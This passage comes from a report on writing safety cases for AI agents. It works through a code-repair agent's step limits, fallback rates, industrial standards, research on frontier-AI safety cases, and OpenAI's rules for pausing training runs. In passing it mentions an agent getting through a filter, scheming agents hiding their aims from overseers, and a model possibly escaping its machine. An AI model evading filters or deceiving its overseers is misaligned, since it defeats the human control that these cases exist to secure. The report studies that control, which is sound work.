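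The company needs the figures to decide whether the agent is worth using. If the agent makes 1,000 repairs a year and 0.1% reach the cutoff, it will restore the old release about once a year. At 5%, it will do so about 50 times, and an engineer might be cheaper.

Cutoffs also affect safety a little, because the fallback can fail. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, a cutoff rate of 0.1% leaves the program broken after 1 run in a million, and a rate of 5% after 1 run in 20,000. The case should state how often the company expects to use the fallback and specify an alarm for heavier use.

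### What a case can require

| Requirement | Can a case require it? | For the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| A hard limit on steps, time and spending | Yes, if something outside the agent enforces it | 400 steps and 100 minutes |
| A safe way to stop at any moment | Yes, if one exists for the task | Work on a copy, and restore the old release |
| Measured checker errors | Yes, for stated kinds of task and error | At most 2% of accepted repairs wrong |
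| A list of assumptions, each with a monitor | Yes, for the assumptions the team has thought of | Model version, step times, cutoff rate |
| A new assessment after the model changes | Yes | The harness refuses to run an unapproved version |
| A correct answer to every task within the limit | No | Some faults are beyond the agent, and others need more than 400 steps |
| A failure rate lower than the evidence supports | No | 3,000 clean runs do not support one in a million |

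A company that cannot accept the last two rows should not use the agent for that job. For instance, if there is no working release to go back to, the company needs a correct repair, and stopping on time is of little help.

### What engineering standards ask

Standards for older kinds of control system treat time as part of safety. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and software safety functions, sets numerical targets at four levels. In its 2010 edition, the target for a function needed no more than once a year is a probability of failing when needed. The target for a function needed more often is a rate of dangerous failures, which at the strictest level must be less than one per 100 million hours. The repair agent's fallback would change category if it were used more than once a year. The same edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

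The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, defines a fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted. Detection and reaction together must fit within this interval. By this measure, the interval in OpenAI's September incident began when the agent got through the filter, long before anyone ordered a stop. Under the standard, engineers also consider how one piece of software could block another or take its processor time.

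UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover, including machine learning, but leaves the developer to justify the numbers. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on AI in safety functions generally, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It groups AI components by how far existing safety methods can assure them, and discusses supervising the less assured ones with conventional software, much as a harness does.

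OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001 as an influence. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a company could satisfy it and still have an agent with no time limit. None of these standards sets a maximum number of steps or minutes for an agent loop, so the team has to derive one from the harm it wants to prevent.

### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

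In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies and regulators use safety cases for the most capable AI systems, citing the method's record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports the proposal only if developers also adopt the methods that produced it, and that most have not.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when work on AI safety cases starts. In established industries, it starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Many AI developers start the case once the model exists, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe mainly because of decisions made during their design. Engineers also test the engines, for example against bird strikes, but the tests are one part of the safety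 argument.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. They see the same worry in an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

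The repair agent's case supports them on this point. Its strongest parts are design decisions, such as the outside timer and the working copy, which might be expensive to add if a company wrote the case after building the agent. But a company that buys a model cannot change how the supplier trained it, and may have only tests and outside limits available.

Lee and colleagues think that older methods need more than stricter application. A conventional case assumes a system with a fixed specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, and a supplier may update the model without the user's agreement. They propose a common vocabulary, so that two teams that write "robust" mean the same thing:

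- Claims can assert a property, state a constraint or concern a capability.
- Arguments can be demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative.
- Evidence can come from tests, the system's inner workings, comparisons, experts, formal methods, use in the field or models.

The categories can overlap. The 400-step limit is a constraint that formal methods can support, while the 2% error rate needs a risk-based argument and test results. Labelling claims this way helps reviewers notice when a team has offered test results for a claim that needs a proof, but it does not help them judge the quality of test results.

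In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a case closer to the repair agent. RobotCorp, an invented company, makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write product code. The danger in this case is scheming, in which the agent hides its real aims from the people who oversee it.

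Barrett and colleagues worry that a safety case can look complete when nobody responsible understands it, especially if an AI wrote part of it. They therefore ask the person who approves the system for a short case about their own understanding. That person should be able to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

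They also ask whether each simplification in the case is "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that the repair agent's odds are fixed is true enough for choosing between a cutoff of 40 steps and one of 400, because a moderate error would only change how often the company uses the fallback, but it is too rough to support a failure rate of 3 in 10 million.

RobotCorp's case also contains a claim about taking the agent down. Barrett and colleagues raise three problems with its timing: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is in force, and code already in products customers have bought. The last problem also limits the repair agent's case. If the company sends its program to customers, restoring the old release on its own servers does not remove a bad repair from the customers' servers.

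Barrett and colleagues found that a company like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently supply one. Without one, the company has to base its argument on the limits it controls, as in the safety case for the repair agent.

### OpenAI's conditions for stopping a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train any frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it is working towards, and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

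The guidelines make the documentation a condition for continuing a run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also recommend an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses the affected run before it leads to harm. The article gives no time limit in minutes, and "before it leads to harm" is hard to test in advance because nobody knows when the harm would have occurred.

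Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had said the month before that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Together these limits allow an hour. In the September run, the alert came well within the target, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after it.

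Control Room's 35 seconds covers only the last part of this sequence, after a person or a system has decided to stop. A claim about the whole sequence needs time limits on detection, decision and shutdown. The decision limit is the hardest to enforce when a person makes the decision. Pausing the run by default while the person decides removes that wait but causes more false stops.

The September guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues object to writing separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, because decisions in one stage affect the risks in another. The procedures OpenAI described in November partly address this objection, since they require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public.

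### Multiplying guarantees across layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose certifying an agent in three layers, using the example of a robot that visits rooms in a care home. One layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot senses its surroundings. Another checks whether the robot is certified for current conditions and limits how long the robot may act before the next checkpoint. The last monitors the robot's movements and can stop it. They argue that no single filter can do all three jobs, because the information needed for them becomes available at different times.

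The probability that all three layers do their jobs is

P(plan acceptable) × P(conditions acceptable, given the plan) × P(movement safe, given both).

This formula is exact and does not assume that the layers fail independently. With values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99, the result is 93.1%. If the true middle value is 0.91, the result falls to 89.2%, so an error in one estimate changes the result by almost the same amount.

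The second and third factors are difficult to estimate. An agent's steps are not independent trials, and Bensalem and colleagues find no existing method that handles this dependence across several different layers. They add that a new model version requires new estimates for every layer.

Suppose the repair agent misreads 1% of its tasks. Each step on a misread task has a 1% chance of damaging the code beyond recovery, and the other tasks carry no risk. Averaged over equally long runs, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step. Multiplying the average chance of surviving a step over 400 steps gives a 96% chance that the code survives, but the true figure is 99%. Neither figure shows that the code has only about a 2% chance of surviving a task the agent has misread.

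If the same language model works in several layers, one mistake may defeat all of them. Whether this makes a multiplied figure too gloomy or too hopeful depends on how the layers combine. Suppose each of three layers fails on 1% of runs:

| Arrangement | Unsafe runs if failures are independent | Unsafe runs if all layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer has to work | 3.0% | 1% |
| One working layer is enough | 1 in a million | 1% |

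Bensalem and colleagues consider systems in which every layer has to work, where a shared failure makes the multiplied figure too pessimistic. Many developers use extra layers as backups, and a shared failure then makes the multiplied figure too optimistic, by a much larger margin. OpenAI, for example, describes its own protections as layers that can cover for one another. The repair agent's counter, timer and expiring passwords are also backups, so its safety case should describe what could defeat all three and should not multiply their failure rates.

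### Whether to state probabilities

Bensalem and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no guarantee wherever one is possible, but argue that a whole agent cannot have one, because the model's output is random and the sensors and surroundings add further uncertainty. A safety case without numbers still involves accepting some risk, but the reader has to guess how much. For example, "accepted repairs are reliable" could mean that 2% are wrong or that 20% are. If the case states the rate, the company can also monitor it, and a regulator can reject it as too high.

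The argument against giving numbers in a safety case is that people will remember "3 in 10 million" and forget that it assumed fixed odds. They may also multiply numbers that shouldn't be multiplied, as with the three backup layers. The largest source of risk is often something nobody can measure, such as whether a future model could escape from its machine. Any figure for that would be somebody's opinion, but it would look like a measurement beside measured rates.

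The disagreement is strongest over these unmeasured doubts. If the company leaves them out, a reader may treat them as zero, which is worse than a rough guess. The 1% doubt about the repair agent's odds was invented, but it showed that the calculated figure was far too low to quote. Such a guess is useful for testing an argument but is a poor basis for a claim, because a slightly different guess could turn a failing case into a passing one.

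The company can state, yes or no, whether the repair agent keeps to its step limit, subject to the listed assumptions. It can report the error rate as 8 wrong repairs in 1,000, with an upper limit of 1.8% after correction. Where the company has only a judgement, it can name the person who made that judgement and say what would change their mind.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. What exactly has to be over by the deadline, and does the clock start with the run, with the fault or with the order to stop?
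2. Do the longest times for all the stages, including retries, add up to less than the deadline?
3. Which component enforces the limit, and what could the agent do to it?
4. Could any path lead to another model call without using up the shared counter?
5. What keeps running after the model falls silent, including on other people's computers?
6. When did somebody last rehearse the fallback with current data and a broken agent machine?
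7. How many accepted answers did people examine, how many were wrong, and how many planted faults did the examiners miss?
8. Which figures come from counts and which from a model of the agent's behaviour? Would the top claim survive if one of them were wrong by a factor of 1,000?
9. If the case multiplies probabilities, does it need every layer to work or only one, and what could make them all fail together?
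10. Which model version, prompt, tools and settings produced the evidence, and what stops the system if one of them changes?
11. What happens automatically when an alarm goes off, and who can overrule it?
12. What did the team change in the design because of something it found while writing the case?
13. Can the person who signs the case explain it without the document, and name a result that would make them withdraw it?
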